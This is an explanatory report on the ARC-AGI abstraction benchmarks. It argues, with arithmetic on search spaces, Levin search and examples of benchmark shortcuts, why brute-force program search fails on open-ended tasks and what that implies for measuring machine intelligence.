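# Why brute-force search fails on open-ended abstraction benchmarks, and what that implies for measuring machine intelligence

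## The puzzles, brute-force search, and the argument in outline

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, is a series of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of puzzles that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. Since 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, has run competitions on the series and produced its later versions. In each puzzle, or task, the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few worked examples and apply it to a new case. The rule is different in every task.

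The benchmark is open-ended in the sense that nobody can list the possible rules. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, deliberately left the space of tasks undefined. A task may use anything the format can express, as long as it requires only basic notions that all people share. "Abstraction" means going from a few examples to the general rule behind them. Chollet and Knoop argue that a computer cannot solve such puzzles just by trying every possibility, and that a good score is therefore evidence of intelligence and not just of computing power.

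The series has three versions so far. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of a thousand grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) keeps the format but has harder rules, often several that interact within one puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, and scores players by how few moves they need.

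### What a solver sees

A task in the first two versions consists of grids of coloured cells. A grid can be any size from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours, which the data files store as the digits 0 to 9. Most grids are well below the size limit. In the 2019 set, the median was 9 rows by 10 columns.

The solver gets demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and then a test input without its output. In 2019, Chollet counted an average of 3.3 demonstration pairs per task, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives a median of three. Most tasks have one test input, and a few have two or three.

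The solver has to construct the missing output grid from scratch, including its height and width. An answer counts only if every cell is right, so a 30-by-30 grid with one wrong cell out of 900 gets no credit. A task with several test inputs counts only if the solver gets all of them right. Some teams track the share of correct cells during development, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, but that share does not count toward the official score.

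In 2019 Chollet allowed three attempts at each test input, which left room for slightly ambiguous tasks and for mistakes in filling in the grid. After each attempt the solver learned only whether the answer was right. The limit is now two attempts for both people and machines, according to the success criterion in ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*.

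### One task from the demonstrations to the answer

A task from the public training set, with the file name 007bbfb7, makes a good first example because its rule is short. Every input is a 3-by-3 grid containing black and one other colour. Every output is 9 by 9. Here is one demonstration pair, with dots for black, the digit 7 for the other colour, and gaps added to make the output easier to read:

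```
input          output

. 7 7          . . .   . 7 7   . 7 7
7 7 7          . . .   7 7 7   7 7 7
. 7 7          . . .   . 7 7   . 7 7

               . 7 7   . 7 7   . 7 7
               7 7 7   7 7 7   7 7 7
               . 7 7   . 7 7   . 7 7

               . . .   . 7 7   . 7 7
               . . .   7 7 7   7 7 7
               . . .   . 7 7   . 7 7
```

In notes on this puzzle, Ciro Santilli starts with the sizes of the input and output. The output is three times as wide and high as the input, which suggests nine blocks in a 3-by-3 arrangement, each the size of the input. A solver who checks the blocks one at a time finds that each is either entirely black or an exact copy of the input. The solver then has to work out which blocks get a copy.

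The pair above does not settle that, because the top-left and bottom-left blocks might always be black. A second demonstration rules this out. Its input has colour 4 in the two top corners and in the middle of the bottom row, and black everywhere else. Its output has copies of the input in the top-left, top-right and bottom-middle blocks. Each of the input's nine cells corresponds by position to one of the output's nine blocks. If the cell is coloured, the block is a copy of the whole input; otherwise, the block is black.

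In the test input, the top and middle rows are coloured, black, coloured, and the bottom row is coloured, coloured, black. Applying the rule gives a 9-by-9 grid with six copies of the input and black blocks at the top middle, centre and bottom right. The solver writes out all 81 cells and submits the grid. The reasoning required only comparing sizes, recognising a copy and matching positions.

### Programs, primitives and priors

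The rule just found is easy to write as a program that takes an input grid and returns an output grid. Much of the work on ARC-AGI treats the tasks this way. Chollet wrote in 2019 that the benchmark is perhaps best understood as one for program synthesis, the branch of computer science that looks for programs matching a given set of inputs and outputs.

A search for programs needs a language to write them in. General-purpose languages such as Python can express the rules, but many solvers use a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language made for one kind of problem. Its basic operations are called primitives. For grids, these might include "rotate", "mirror" or "keep the largest object". A program combines primitives, for example by keeping the largest object and then mirroring it.

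A solver can run a candidate program on the demonstration inputs and compare the results with the demonstration outputs. If they all match, the program is consistent, but it can still be wrong. A small example from ARC Prize's guide illustrates this. The grids are 2 by 2. Each input has one coloured cell and the other three are black. Each output has that colour in all four cells, so the intended rule is to fill the grid with the colour that is not black. In all three demonstrations, the coloured cell happens to be in the left column, so a program that looks for a colour only in that column and fills the grid with it is also consistent. In the test input, the coloured cell is at the bottom right. A program that follows the intended rule gives the correct answer, while the left-column program finds no colour and leaves the grid black.

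People choose the first rule without hesitation because they bring priors to the puzzle. A prior is knowledge or an assumption that a solver has before it sees the task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* separates priors from experience, by which it means the new relevant information that a solver picks up about the task. A machine can get priors in several ways. A programmer who includes "keep the largest object" among the primitives gives the solver the concept of an object, and a model trained on millions of grids has absorbed assumptions about grids.

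In 2019, Chollet sketched a hypothetical solver that combines these pieces. Developers would first build a DSL able to express the solution to any ARC task, with the basic human notions built into it. Given a task, the solver would generate candidate programs that turn the demonstration inputs into their outputs, reusing fragments that had helped on earlier tasks. It would then rank the candidates by simplicity or likelihood and use the best three for its three attempts. Chollet thus accepted search as part of a solver and objected only to search that relies on trying large numbers of programs.

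### Three things that people call brute force

Writers on ARC-AGI use "brute force" for at least three procedures.

The crudest kind of brute-force search enumerates answers by filling in the output grid in every possible way. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) lists resistance to this kind of search among the benchmark's aims, and describes brute force as trying every permutation of a solution. The attempt limit is a direct obstacle because the solver has only two official guesses and can't use the demonstrations, which contain other grids, to check a candidate answer privately.

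Enumerating programs avoids that difficulty, because each program can be tested against the demonstrations. The solver works through combinations of primitives, keeps any that fit the demonstrations, and runs them on the test input. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) says the classical ARC solvers worked this way, trying chains of transformations, sometimes with heavily optimised code, until they found chains that fitted the demonstrations. Chollet and colleagues refer to the same procedure when they list "less brute-forcible" among the goals of ARC-AGI-2.

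The third procedure is to draw many samples from a trained model. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write Python programs for each task, 2,048 of them in one configuration, and checked them automatically against the demonstrations. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, class this as brute force too, because each further gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of programs, which they take to be the mark of brute-force search. Melanie Mitchell, in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, says the same method raises the question of how much brute-force computation a solver can use before it violates the spirit of the contest. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) quotes an interview in which Chollet discusses OpenAI's reasoning model o1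 and old-fashioned program enumeration as two ways of improving performance through search.

Sampling programs from GPT-4o resembles enumeration in the amount of computation it takes, but the mechanisms differ. An enumerator tries candidates in the same fixed order for every task. GPT-4o reads the demonstrations before it writes anything, and its training makes some programs far more likely than others. This report therefore uses "brute-force search" to mean trying candidates in an order that doesn't depend on the task until one fits, whether the candidates are answers or programs. Sampling from a trained model is guided search, in which learned or hand-written knowledge determines which candidates come first. The distinction matters for the argument below because evidence that one kind of search fails need not count against the other.

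### The argument

The benchmark grew out of a complaint about how researchers usually measure progress. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a high level of skill at one activity reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. A person has to learn to play chess well, and that learning shows intelligence, whereas a chess program's skill may come entirely from the people who wrote it. A better test would therefore have to limit the training data and built-in knowledge a system can use, and pose problems that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

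No single text sets out the resulting argument in full, but Knoop and Chollet come close in a list of four features that make the benchmark special. Put together from that list, from Chollet's original paper and from later ARC Prize publications, it has four premises:

1. There are too many candidates to enumerate. The number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length that trying them all is impractical.
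2. Every task has its own rule, so neither a system nor its developers can prepare the solutions in advance.
3. Humans solve the tasks from a few priors, and developers can give machines the same priors. A machine that fails does not fail because it lacks some specialised piece of knowledge.
4. The design of the test closes the remaining shortcuts, a shortcut being any way to score well without the ability that the test is meant to measure.

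The conclusion is that a high score shows efficient acquisition of new skills, which is roughly what Chollet means by intelligence.

This is an argument by elimination. A system might pass by trying everything, by having studied the answers, by knowing things other test-takers do not, or through a flaw in the test. Once the premises rule out these routes, the only explanation left for a high score is that the system worked out each rule when it encountered the puzzle.

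The first premise rests on what Knoop and Chollet call combinatorial explosion. They write that program synthesis can work with very few examples, but the set of programs it must consider grows combinatorially with program size. They make the separate point that brute-force search "is not a demonstration of intelligence" even where it succeeds. If they are right about that, the conclusion depends even more on the first premise, because any task solved by enumeration adds to a system's score without providing evidence of its intelligence.

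*ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet and colleagues, states the second premise most fully, saying that every task "follows a different underlying logic" and requires its own discovery of the rule. They call the impossibility of preparing for any task the benchmark's defining characteristic. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to solve tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

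The third premise draws on Core Knowledge, a psychological theory that humans start with basic notions of objects, agents, number and geometry. Chollet restricted the tasks to such notions and left out language and facts about the world, so that people and machines could compete on comparable terms. ARC Prize argues that if a system knew much more about the tasks than humans do, its score would measure how cleverly its developers had encoded that knowledge. On its page about the first version, *ARC-AGI-1*, the organisation writes that a solver must deduce the rules through abstraction, inference and prior knowledge "rather than brute-force or extensive training".

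The fourth premise covers several precautions. The organisers keep some test tasks secret. They limit the number of attempts and, in the competitions, the computing time. People write most of the tasks by hand, because developers could reverse-engineer a single generating program. Later versions add measures such as the move count in ARC-AGI-3, which penalises a system for blindly trying many options.

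In the 2019 paper, Chollet called his claims about what a human-level ARC solver would mean "highly speculative". He wrote that they may prove entirely wrong, especially if the benchmark has unforeseen weaknesses that unintelligent shortcuts can exploit. The following sections test each premise in turn, beginning with the number of candidates.

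## How fast the candidates multiply

The first premise is about quantity, so arithmetic can test much of it. The result depends on whether a solver enumerates answers or the programs that produce them.

### Counting answers

An output grid of 10 rows and 10 columns has 100 cells, each of which can be any of ten colours, so there are 10^100 ways to fill it. The solver has two attempts. Even a 3-by-3 grid can be filled in a billion ways, and these figures assume the solver already knows the size of the grid.

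A solver can't get more attempts by using a faster computer, but can reduce the number of candidates by finding patterns in the task. In the task with nine blocks, the output has 81 cells, which can be filled in 10^81 ways. A solver who sees that every output uses only black and one other colour has 2^81 candidates left, or about 2.4 × 10^24. One who also sees that each block is either black or a copy of the input has only 2^9, or 512. Two attempts are still far too few to guess among these, but the solver is close to finding the rule.

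### Counting programs

Since a solver can test programs on the demonstrations, the attempt limit matters less for them, and the obstacle is their number.

Suppose a DSL has 150 primitives, each of which turns one grid into another, and a program is a chain of primitives. That is a realistic size. Singhal and Shroff (2024), in *ConceptSearch*, count 142 one-argument functions in the program that won the first ARC competition in 2020, and the research review *ARC-AGI 2025* (2025) counts 160 primitives in ARC-DSL, a language that Michael Hodel wrote for these puzzles. With 150 choices at each step, the number of chains is 150 multiplied by itself once for every step:

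| Steps in the chain | Number of programs | Time at a million programs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 × 10^8 | 8 minutes |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 132 days |
| 8 | 2.6 × 10^17 | 8,000 years |

Faster hardware extends the search only slightly. A computer a thousand times as fast would still need eight years to search the eight-step chains. In the same amount of time, it could search chains about 1.4 steps longer.

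Candidates multiply even faster in real languages because most useful operations take arguments. "Recolour" needs an old colour and a new one, which makes 90 variants of a single primitive. "Move" needs a direction and a distance. Other operations, such as overlaying one grid on another, take two grids, and each grid can come from its own program. The language above has 22,500 two-step chains, so an overlay of two such chains already has about 500 million versions. A conditional rule ("if the grid is symmetric, do this, otherwise do that") has three parts to fill in. Singhal and Shroff write that, for this reason, search can scale poorly to complex problems even with a carefully made DSL.

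### Description length and Levin's search

The same point holds in algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that does not assume chains or any particular number of primitives. It measures an object's complexity by its description length, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a given language. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a string with the short description "32 repetitions of '01'". A string of random digits usually has no description much shorter than itself.

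The rule of an ARC-AGI task also has a description length. In the chain language, picking one of 150 primitives takes about 7.2 bits, so an eight-step rule is about 58 bits long. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible programs, so there are about 2^58 programs of that length, roughly the figure in the last row of the table.

Trying programs strictly in order of length has a practical flaw. Some programs never stop, and a solver that waits for one of them will never reach the next. The mathematician Leonid Levin found a way round this in 1973. Levin later recalled that the idea grew out of the work of Andrey Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff, who had independently arrived at the definition of description length. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out the procedure in a form that an ordinary computer can follow:

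1. Choose a small time budget of t steps.
2. Run every program that is at most log₂ t bits long. A program of length l gets t/2^l steps, so each extra bit halves a program's share.
3. If a program produces a solution that passes the check, stop.
4. Otherwise double t and start again.

No program in the code used here is the beginning of another, so the shares in a round with budget t add up to at most t steps. If the search stops in a round with budget T, it has taken at most 2 + 4 + ... + T steps in total, which is less than 2T. The successful program has length l and needs t* steps to run and check, and its share of the last round was T/2^l. If it needed exactly that share, then T = 2^l × t*, and the whole search took less than 2^(l+1) × t* steps. If its share was larger than it needed, this bound can double. Apart from these small factors, the search time is 2 to the power of the program's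 length, times its running time.

On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, searching for a program that runs for 1,000 steps takes about a second if the program is 20 bits long. At 40 bits the search takes about 13 days, and at 60 bits it takes more than 36,000 years.

The theorem supports the first premise but also limits it. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, Levin stated that any problem of this type has an algorithm whose running time is within a constant factor of the best possible, apart from a small added term. The factor depends on the length of the best program, not on the particular case. Given unlimited time, blind search therefore always finds a solution if one exists. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) conclude that speed is the only real difficulty wherever solutions can be checked reliably. They credit Solomonoff with observing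 that experience can speed up the search, because a solver that reuses parts of earlier solutions can write the next one more concisely. Without such help, the constant factor is usually too large for practical use, as Hutter says of Levin's search in its original form.

### What merging, pruning and working backwards save

The counts so far include many programs that duplicate what others do. For example, four quarter turns leave a grid unchanged, and any chain of quarter turns and reflections, however long, has the same effect as one of eight transformations.

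To limit the number of candidates, search programs build small programs first, combine them into bigger ones, and discard any new program that behaves like one they already have. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) calls this the key idea behind the method. *EcoSearch* (2024) defines two programs as observationally equivalent if they give the same output on every example input. A bigger program's output on the examples depends only on the outputs of its parts, so replacing a part with an equivalent one doesn't change that output. If some program fits all the examples, the search will therefore keep an equivalent program that is no larger.

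Merging can remove most of the candidates. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (Barke, Peleg and Polikarpova, 2020) uses a toy text-editing language with four basic items and two operations, one that joins two strings and one that replaces part of a string. One level of nesting gives 80 programs, which merging reduces to 15. Three levels would give about 2 × 10^17, which merging reduces to about 30 million. The merged counts still rise with each level of nesting, from 4 to 15, then to 1,023 and then to about 30 million, and a search in order of nesting depth failed to find a three-level solution within 20 minutes.

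Barke and colleagues then changed only the order of the search, sorting programs by number of symbols instead of depth of nesting, and it found the same ten-symbol solution in one second. For a harder version of the task, the shortest solution has 19 symbols, and the improved search could not find it in 20 minutes.

Another method uses constraints to rule out redundant programs before the search builds them, for instance by allowing only one order when two orders give the same result. *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (2025) compares enumeration with and without such constraints for programs of 12 symbols. Without them, the search took 3,000 times as long in one language, 123 and 12 times as long in two others, and only 2.5 times as long in a language for lists. The benefit grows with the size of the space, but it also depends on how redundant the language is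 without the constraints.

Pruning goes further and drops programs that look unlikely to lead to the target. In *Oriented Metrics for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis*, Meyer and Tepe (2025) do this by measuring the distance from a program's output to the desired one, using a measure that depends on direction. If the target is "POPL" and joining strings is the only operation, then "PO" is a useful piece, but a string that contains "POPL" plus other characters is useless, because joining never shortens a string. Their solver was 27 times as fast as the best competitor on one kind of problem and 75 times as fast as an earlier solver on another.

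Pruning can discard a piece that the solution needs. For example, in a grid language that can crop, a solution may have to build a grid bigger than the output and then cut it down. Pruning towards the target also uses the task to decide which candidates to keep, so it is a step from brute-force search towards guided search.

In theory, searching from both ends reduces the search the most. A solver runs all four-step chains forwards from the input and all four-step chains backwards from the output, then looks for a grid that both sets of chains reach. This takes about a billion chains and 17 minutes, compared with 2.6 × 10^17 chains and 8,000 years for trying every eight-step chain.

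But every primitive must be reversible. A rotation can be reversed, but "keep the largest object" can't, because many different grids have the same largest object. Some operations are reversible if the solver knows part of their input. For example, when the output consists of two grids side by side and the solver has already produced the left one, it can read off the right one and make that its new target.

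In *Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning*, Alford, Gandhi and colleagues (2021) tested two-way search on 18 ARC tasks about symmetry, with six operations and a trained network choosing the moves. It solved 14 tasks, no better than a version that only worked forwards. Two-way search did much better on number puzzles. In one, the solver has to reach a given number from 2 by doubling and adding one. Working backwards makes this easy, since an odd number can only have come from adding one. The two-way solver reached every target in a test set of 500, and the forward-only solver failed. In a second kind of puzzle, which asks for arithmetic expressions with a given value, the two-way solver had an advantage even where a single move was enough. Alford and colleagues call that suspicious, because direction should make no difference there. How much a solver gains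 from working backwards therefore depends heavily on the operations, and those in the ARC experiment were unusually easy to reverse.

None of these methods ends the exponential growth. Merging and pruning reduce the number of choices that matter at each step, and searching from both ends halves the number of steps. If they cut the 150 choices to 30, eight-step chains would take about a week instead of 8,000 years, but twelve-step chains would still take nearly 17,000 years. The methods let search reach longer rules, which can be enough to solve many tasks if most of their rules are short. ARC Prize has conceded that a large fraction of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks are susceptible to brute-force program search.

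### Several programs fit, and they disagree

Even a faster search can find a program that is consistent with the demonstrations but wrong, like the left-column program in the 2-by-2 example. Levin's search needs a check that recognises a solution, and ARC-AGI's demonstrations provide only part of one. Achille and Soatto limit their theorems to problems with a complete check, and they acknowledge that most real problems also involve uncertainty about what counts as right.

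Here is a small task made up to show the difficulty. Each output is a single cell, and dots stand for black.

```
          demonstrations               test

input     3 3 3    8 8 .    4 4 4      7 . .
          . . .    . . .    . . .      . . .
          5 . .    . 2 .    6 6 .      1 1 1

output    3        8        4          ?
```

One program keeps the largest object and returns its colour, while another does the same with the topmost object. Both have two steps and reproduce all three demonstrations, but on the test input the first returns 1 and the second returns 7. A careful puzzle maker would include another demonstration, with the largest object at the bottom, to show which program is right. But with about three demonstrations per task, a puzzle maker can easily fail to rule out a program they never thought of.

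With more computing time, a search finds more programs that fit the demonstrations. In a general-purpose language, some program can always fit them by storing the demonstration grids, returning the stored output for each stored input, and returning a black grid for any other input. Such a program passes every check without capturing the rule behind the task.

Merging programs that give the same outputs can also discard the right program. The two programs above give the same outputs on all the demonstration inputs, so a search that compares them only there will keep just one, which may be the wrong one. Solvers can avoid this by also comparing programs on the test input, which they are allowed to see.

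A solver that finds several consistent programs needs a way to choose between them. The classic answer is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. A program that memorises the demonstrations would not be chosen, because storing whole grids makes it long. *ARC-AGI 2025* builds its baseline solver on the same idea, listing all programs roughly in order of size and taking the shortest that fits. It describes this method as horribly inefficient but says it would probably work.

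Solomonoff gave the principle a mathematical form. As Hutter explains, Solomonoff's method keeps every program that fits the data, gives a program of length l the weight 2^(−l), and adds up the weights of the programs that make each prediction, so short programs dominate the total. For any sequence that a computer can generate, the predictions quickly approach certainty as data accumulate.

There is also some practical evidence for this. Barke and colleagues compared their solver, Probe, with CVC4, the winner of a 2019 program-synthesis competition. CVC4 solved more problems, but its programs were nine times as long on average. On the few problems for which more data existed, CVC4's programs were right on only 68 per cent of new cases, while Probe's were right on all.

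Chollet nevertheless wrote in 2019 that he did not expect the simplest program that works on the demonstrations to generalize well to the test. He argues that the shortest program contains only what was needed for the cases already seen, and may omit information that new cases require. In his example, the point −0.75 on a line is labeled "false" and the point 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is greater than 0", but it fails on a third point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

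The example proves that the shortest rule can fail, but not that it usually does. If the third point had been false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. Chollet must also assume that test cases tend to differ from the demonstrations in ways that make the shortest rule fail. A puzzle maker can arrange that, and the made-up task above happens to do it. If its language has a primitive that cuts out the top-left cell, that one step is the shortest consistent program, and it outputs 7, which is wrong if the puzzle maker had the largest object in mind.

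Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns long sequences of data, and an ARC-AGI task offers about three demonstrations and one test. But his method does suggest a sensible way to use two attempts. With 150 primitives, a one-step program has a weight of 1/150 and a two-step program 1/22,500. In the made-up task, the answer 7 collects far more weight than the answer 1, so a solver would submit 7 first and then 1, and would pass even though its highest-weighted program was wrong. Similarly, if a program that fits every demonstration gives the wrong answer on the test, Singhal and Shroff's solver keeps searching until it has used three attempts.

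Achille and Soatto dispute the broader claim that simplicity aids learning. They show that the complexity of the data's source limits how much a solver can gain from past data, so a solver can learn little from a very simple source. But their result concerns how quickly a solver finds answers it can check, not which of two consistent programs to trust when no check is available.

Chollet disagrees with the defenders of short programs less than it seems. He objects to selecting programs by length alone, but the ranking step in his own sketch of a solver may use simplicity, and he suggests training that step on programs that solved earlier tasks. People write ARC-AGI tasks for other people, so the intended rule is likely to be simple in human terms. Whether it is also the shortest program depends on the programming language in which the solver measures length.

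### A rule is long or short in some language

One of Alford and colleagues' languages for grids had only five operations, including turning a grid clockwise, flipping it vertically, and stacking one grid on top of another. It had no operation for placing two grids side by side, so a program had to reflect both grids across a diagonal, stack them, and reflect the result back. This takes seven operations, compared with one in a language that has side-by-side stacking as a primitive.

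The choice of language can greatly change how long a search takes, even though its effect on description length is limited. Hutter cites a theorem that switching from one general-purpose language to another changes any description length by no more than a fixed number of bits, because a program in the second language can begin with a translator for the first. That constant hardly matters for questions about very long strings, but search time grows as 2 to the power of the length, so a difference of 30 bits makes the search about a billion times as long.

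The first premise therefore holds only for a particular language and search budget. At a million programs a second, a rule that takes eight steps in a language of 150 primitives would take too long to find by plain enumeration. If another language of the same size expresses that rule in three steps, the search takes less than four seconds.

Chollet and colleagues write on the ARC Prize page introducing ARC-AGI-2 that brute-force search "could eventually solve ARC-AGI" with unlimited resources and time. This slightly overstates what search alone can do. An unlimited search would find the intended program, but it would also find every other program that fits the demonstrations, and the solver would still have to get the right answer within its two attempts.

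## What a different rule for every task prevents

The number of candidates determines how much work a solver must do once it has a task. The second premise, that every task has its own rule, applies earlier, when developers can study a test and build what they learn into their system.

### Whose intelligence a score measures

Suppose every task in a benchmark had the same rule, "keep the largest object". A developer could look at two or three tasks, write a one-line program, and get a perfect score on thousands of grids. The program generalizes by the usual standard of machine learning, because the grids are new to it. Chollet calls this system-centric generalization and points out that it ignores whatever knowledge the developer put in. He writes of a similar case that "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". Developer-aware generalization counts the developer as part of the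 system, so a situation must be new to the developer too. The one-line program shows no generalization of this kind, because the developer had already worked out the rule.

Human intelligence tests have this weakness when machines take them. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) demonstrated it in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* with a program of about 960 lines. They looked through published tests and found that most questions belong to a few types, such as continuing a series of numbers or finding letters that complete two words. Their program uses keywords to identify the type, then applies a method written for that type. For a number series, it checks for a constant difference, a constant ratio and a few other familiar patterns, then computes the next term.

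Over twelve tests the program averaged 96, close to the human average of 100, with scores from 59 to 112.5. People helped it by retyping most of the questions in a format it could read, and for types it could not handle, such as picture questions, it received the score expected from guessing. But the program took only a quarter of a semester's work by a third-year student, according to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*.

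They add that the program could pass tests it had not seen before. Keeping the questions secret would therefore not have been enough, because new questions were still of familiar types. One response is to keep only the types that machines fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo object that this produces something like a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. Such a test separates people from current machines without measuring intelligence, and designers have to replace it as machines improve. Chollet instead made every question its own type.

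### Tests that a program generates

A designer who wants an endless supply of new questions can have a program write them. The C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, generates its questions this way from computational principles. The solver has to continue a series of letters, such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because two series alternate, one running backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and the other moving forward two letters at a time (a, c, e, g).

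Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, explains that the difficulty of each C-test item comes from the shortest program that generates the series, counting both the program's length and the logarithm of the number of steps it takes. The sum of the two is roughly the logarithm of the time Levin's search would need to find the program. People did worse on items with higher values, and their results correlated with their scores on ordinary IQ tests.

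The C-Test thus had a mathematical account of how hard each question is, which most intelligence tests lack. Yet according to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, the program written for IQ tests scored slightly better than humans on it and solved some of the items rated as complex. The ratings apply to a solver that starts from the basic instructions of the language, but a program that already contains a routine for a type of series has much less to find.

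With enough generated puzzles, developers do not even have to work out the types themselves, because a model can learn the regularities. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) reviews attempts with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic intelligence test. Each puzzle is a 3-by-3 arrangement of figures with the last one missing, and the solver picks it from eight options. The standard test has only 60 problems, far too few to train a neural network, so researchers wrote generators. One produced 1.2 million training puzzles, and the best of the first networks reached 63 per cent on its puzzles, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. That network did notably worse when the test puzzles used combinations or values missing from the training set.

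Another team suspected that these puzzles were too much alike, and built a more varied set of 70,000, called RAVEN. College students got about 84 per cent of them right. But the generator made each of the seven wrong options by changing one attribute of the correct figure, such as its shape, shading or size. If three of the wrong options differ in shape, two in shading and two in size, then five of the eight options have the correct shape, six have the correct shading and six have the correct size. A solver can therefore find the answer without looking at the puzzle, by choosing the option that has the most common shape, shading and size.

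Hu and colleagues trained a network on the eight options alone, and it scored about 90 per cent, which is higher than the students scored with the whole puzzle. They then rebalanced the options to remove the clue. Mitchell reports that some methods that had done well on RAVEN did much worse on the new version, and that nobody can be sure it is free of subtler clues. RAVEN was meant to fix an earlier generator's lack of variety, but its makers introduced a new regularity without noticing.

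### Why people write the tasks

Chollet had the C-Test in mind when he decided that people should write most of the ARC tasks, so that developers would have no generator to reverse-engineer. He thought a generating program would probably be simple, since the test's designer would have to write it.

A generator also gives developers unlimited training data. Chollet illustrates the danger with a system that stores situations and the right response to each in a table, then handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. The system can barely generalize, but it can master any task for which developers can generate enough data, because some stored situation will always be close to the new one. He makes this criticism of CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, two game benchmarks that test systems on unseen levels but give the systems' developers the program that generates the levels.

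Variety is meant to discourage hard-coding. The first version had hundreds of tasks with limited overlap, and Chollet argued that this makes it less practical to write a separate solution for each one, even for the published evaluation tasks. Still, at half an hour per task, one programmer could hard-code solutions to the 400 published evaluation tasks in 200 hours. Those solutions would be of little use on unpublished tasks, whereas the IQ program's methods carried over to unseen tests.

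### Memorizing and enumerating

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* states the second premise: "Each task is unique, which rules out memorization." That claim is reasonable, but unique tasks don't rule out brute-force search, which starts afresh on each task and doesn't depend on having seen the rule before. The same paper reports that a brute-force program search won the first ARC competition in 2020.

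Giving every task a different rule prevents a solver from reusing memorized solutions, but it does not by itself prevent brute-force search. A benchmark could use only rules that chain two operations from a set of 32. There are 1,024 such chains, enough for a thousand tasks without a repeated rule if no two chains have the same effect. An enumerator testing a million programs a second would still solve each task in about a thousandth of a second. If all the tasks instead shared one rule that took twelve steps in a language of 150 primitives, enumeration at the same speed would need about four trillion years, but a developer who recognised the rule could write it down once and solve the whole benchmark.

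Enumeration fails because of the length of the rule in the solver's language. Having a different rule for every task also adds search time, because the solver has to search again for each task and can't reuse a rule it has already found. But that only multiplies the time by the number of tasks. If searching all four-step chains takes about eight minutes, a hundred tasks take about 14 hours. Adding one more step to the rules multiplies the search time by 150.

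CompressARC, which is not an enumerator, gives some evidence on this point. According to Chollet and colleagues, it trains a new, randomly initialised small neural network on each puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes. It carries nothing over from other puzzles, so repeated rules could not have helped it. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set but only 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Both versions give every task its own rule, so uniqueness can't explain the drop, which is more likely due to the greater complexity of ARC-AGI-2's rules.

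An enumerator can meet the definition of developer-aware generalization, since it sometimes solves tasks that its developer has never seen. Chollet says that a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possibility does not generalize, because it faces no uncertainty. But an enumerator does face uncertainty on an ARC-AGI task, because several programs may fit the examples and give different answers for the test input. The second premise therefore does not rule out brute-force search, and the argument has to rely on the first premise to do so.

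### How different the rules really are

Chollet listed limited diversity among the weaknesses of his benchmark. He wrote that with only a thousand tasks, there may be some conceptual overlap across many of them, which could allow unintelligent shortcuts. Tasks with different rules can still share parts. For example, a solver that has found the rule "keep the largest object and mirror it" already has half of the rule "keep the largest object and recolour it".

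His sketch of a solver uses this overlap by recombining fragments of programs that helped on earlier tasks. Plain enumeration would need about 8,000 years to find an eight-step rule in the language of 150 primitives. If the solver has already stored four consecutive steps of that rule from an earlier solution as a new primitive, the rule takes five steps in a language of 151 primitives, and the search takes 22 hours. If it has stored the other four steps as a primitive too, the rule takes two steps and the search takes a fraction of a second.

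Each stored fragment adds another choice at every step of the search. With a thousand of them in the language, the five-step search would take 64 years instead of 22 hours. Reuse therefore helps only if the same fragments keep recurring and the solver is selective about which ones it stores. According to Chollet and colleagues, Eric Pang's entry in the 2025 competition wrote its solutions in Python and built up a library of reusable abstractions to guide the search for further programs.

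*ARC-AGI-3* explains how the benchmark's designers tried to measure overlap between games. They checked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, they considered the games probably too similar. This test catches near-copies, but it is lenient enough to pass games that share most of their building blocks. If two games have solutions of 100 lines each, and 90 of those lines are the same, a combined program needs 110 lines. That is only 45 per cent shorter than 200, so the games count as distinct. If the separate solutions are already as short as possible, the combined program can't be shorter than the longer of them, because it solves that game too. It can then reach the threshold only if it is no longer than either solution alone.

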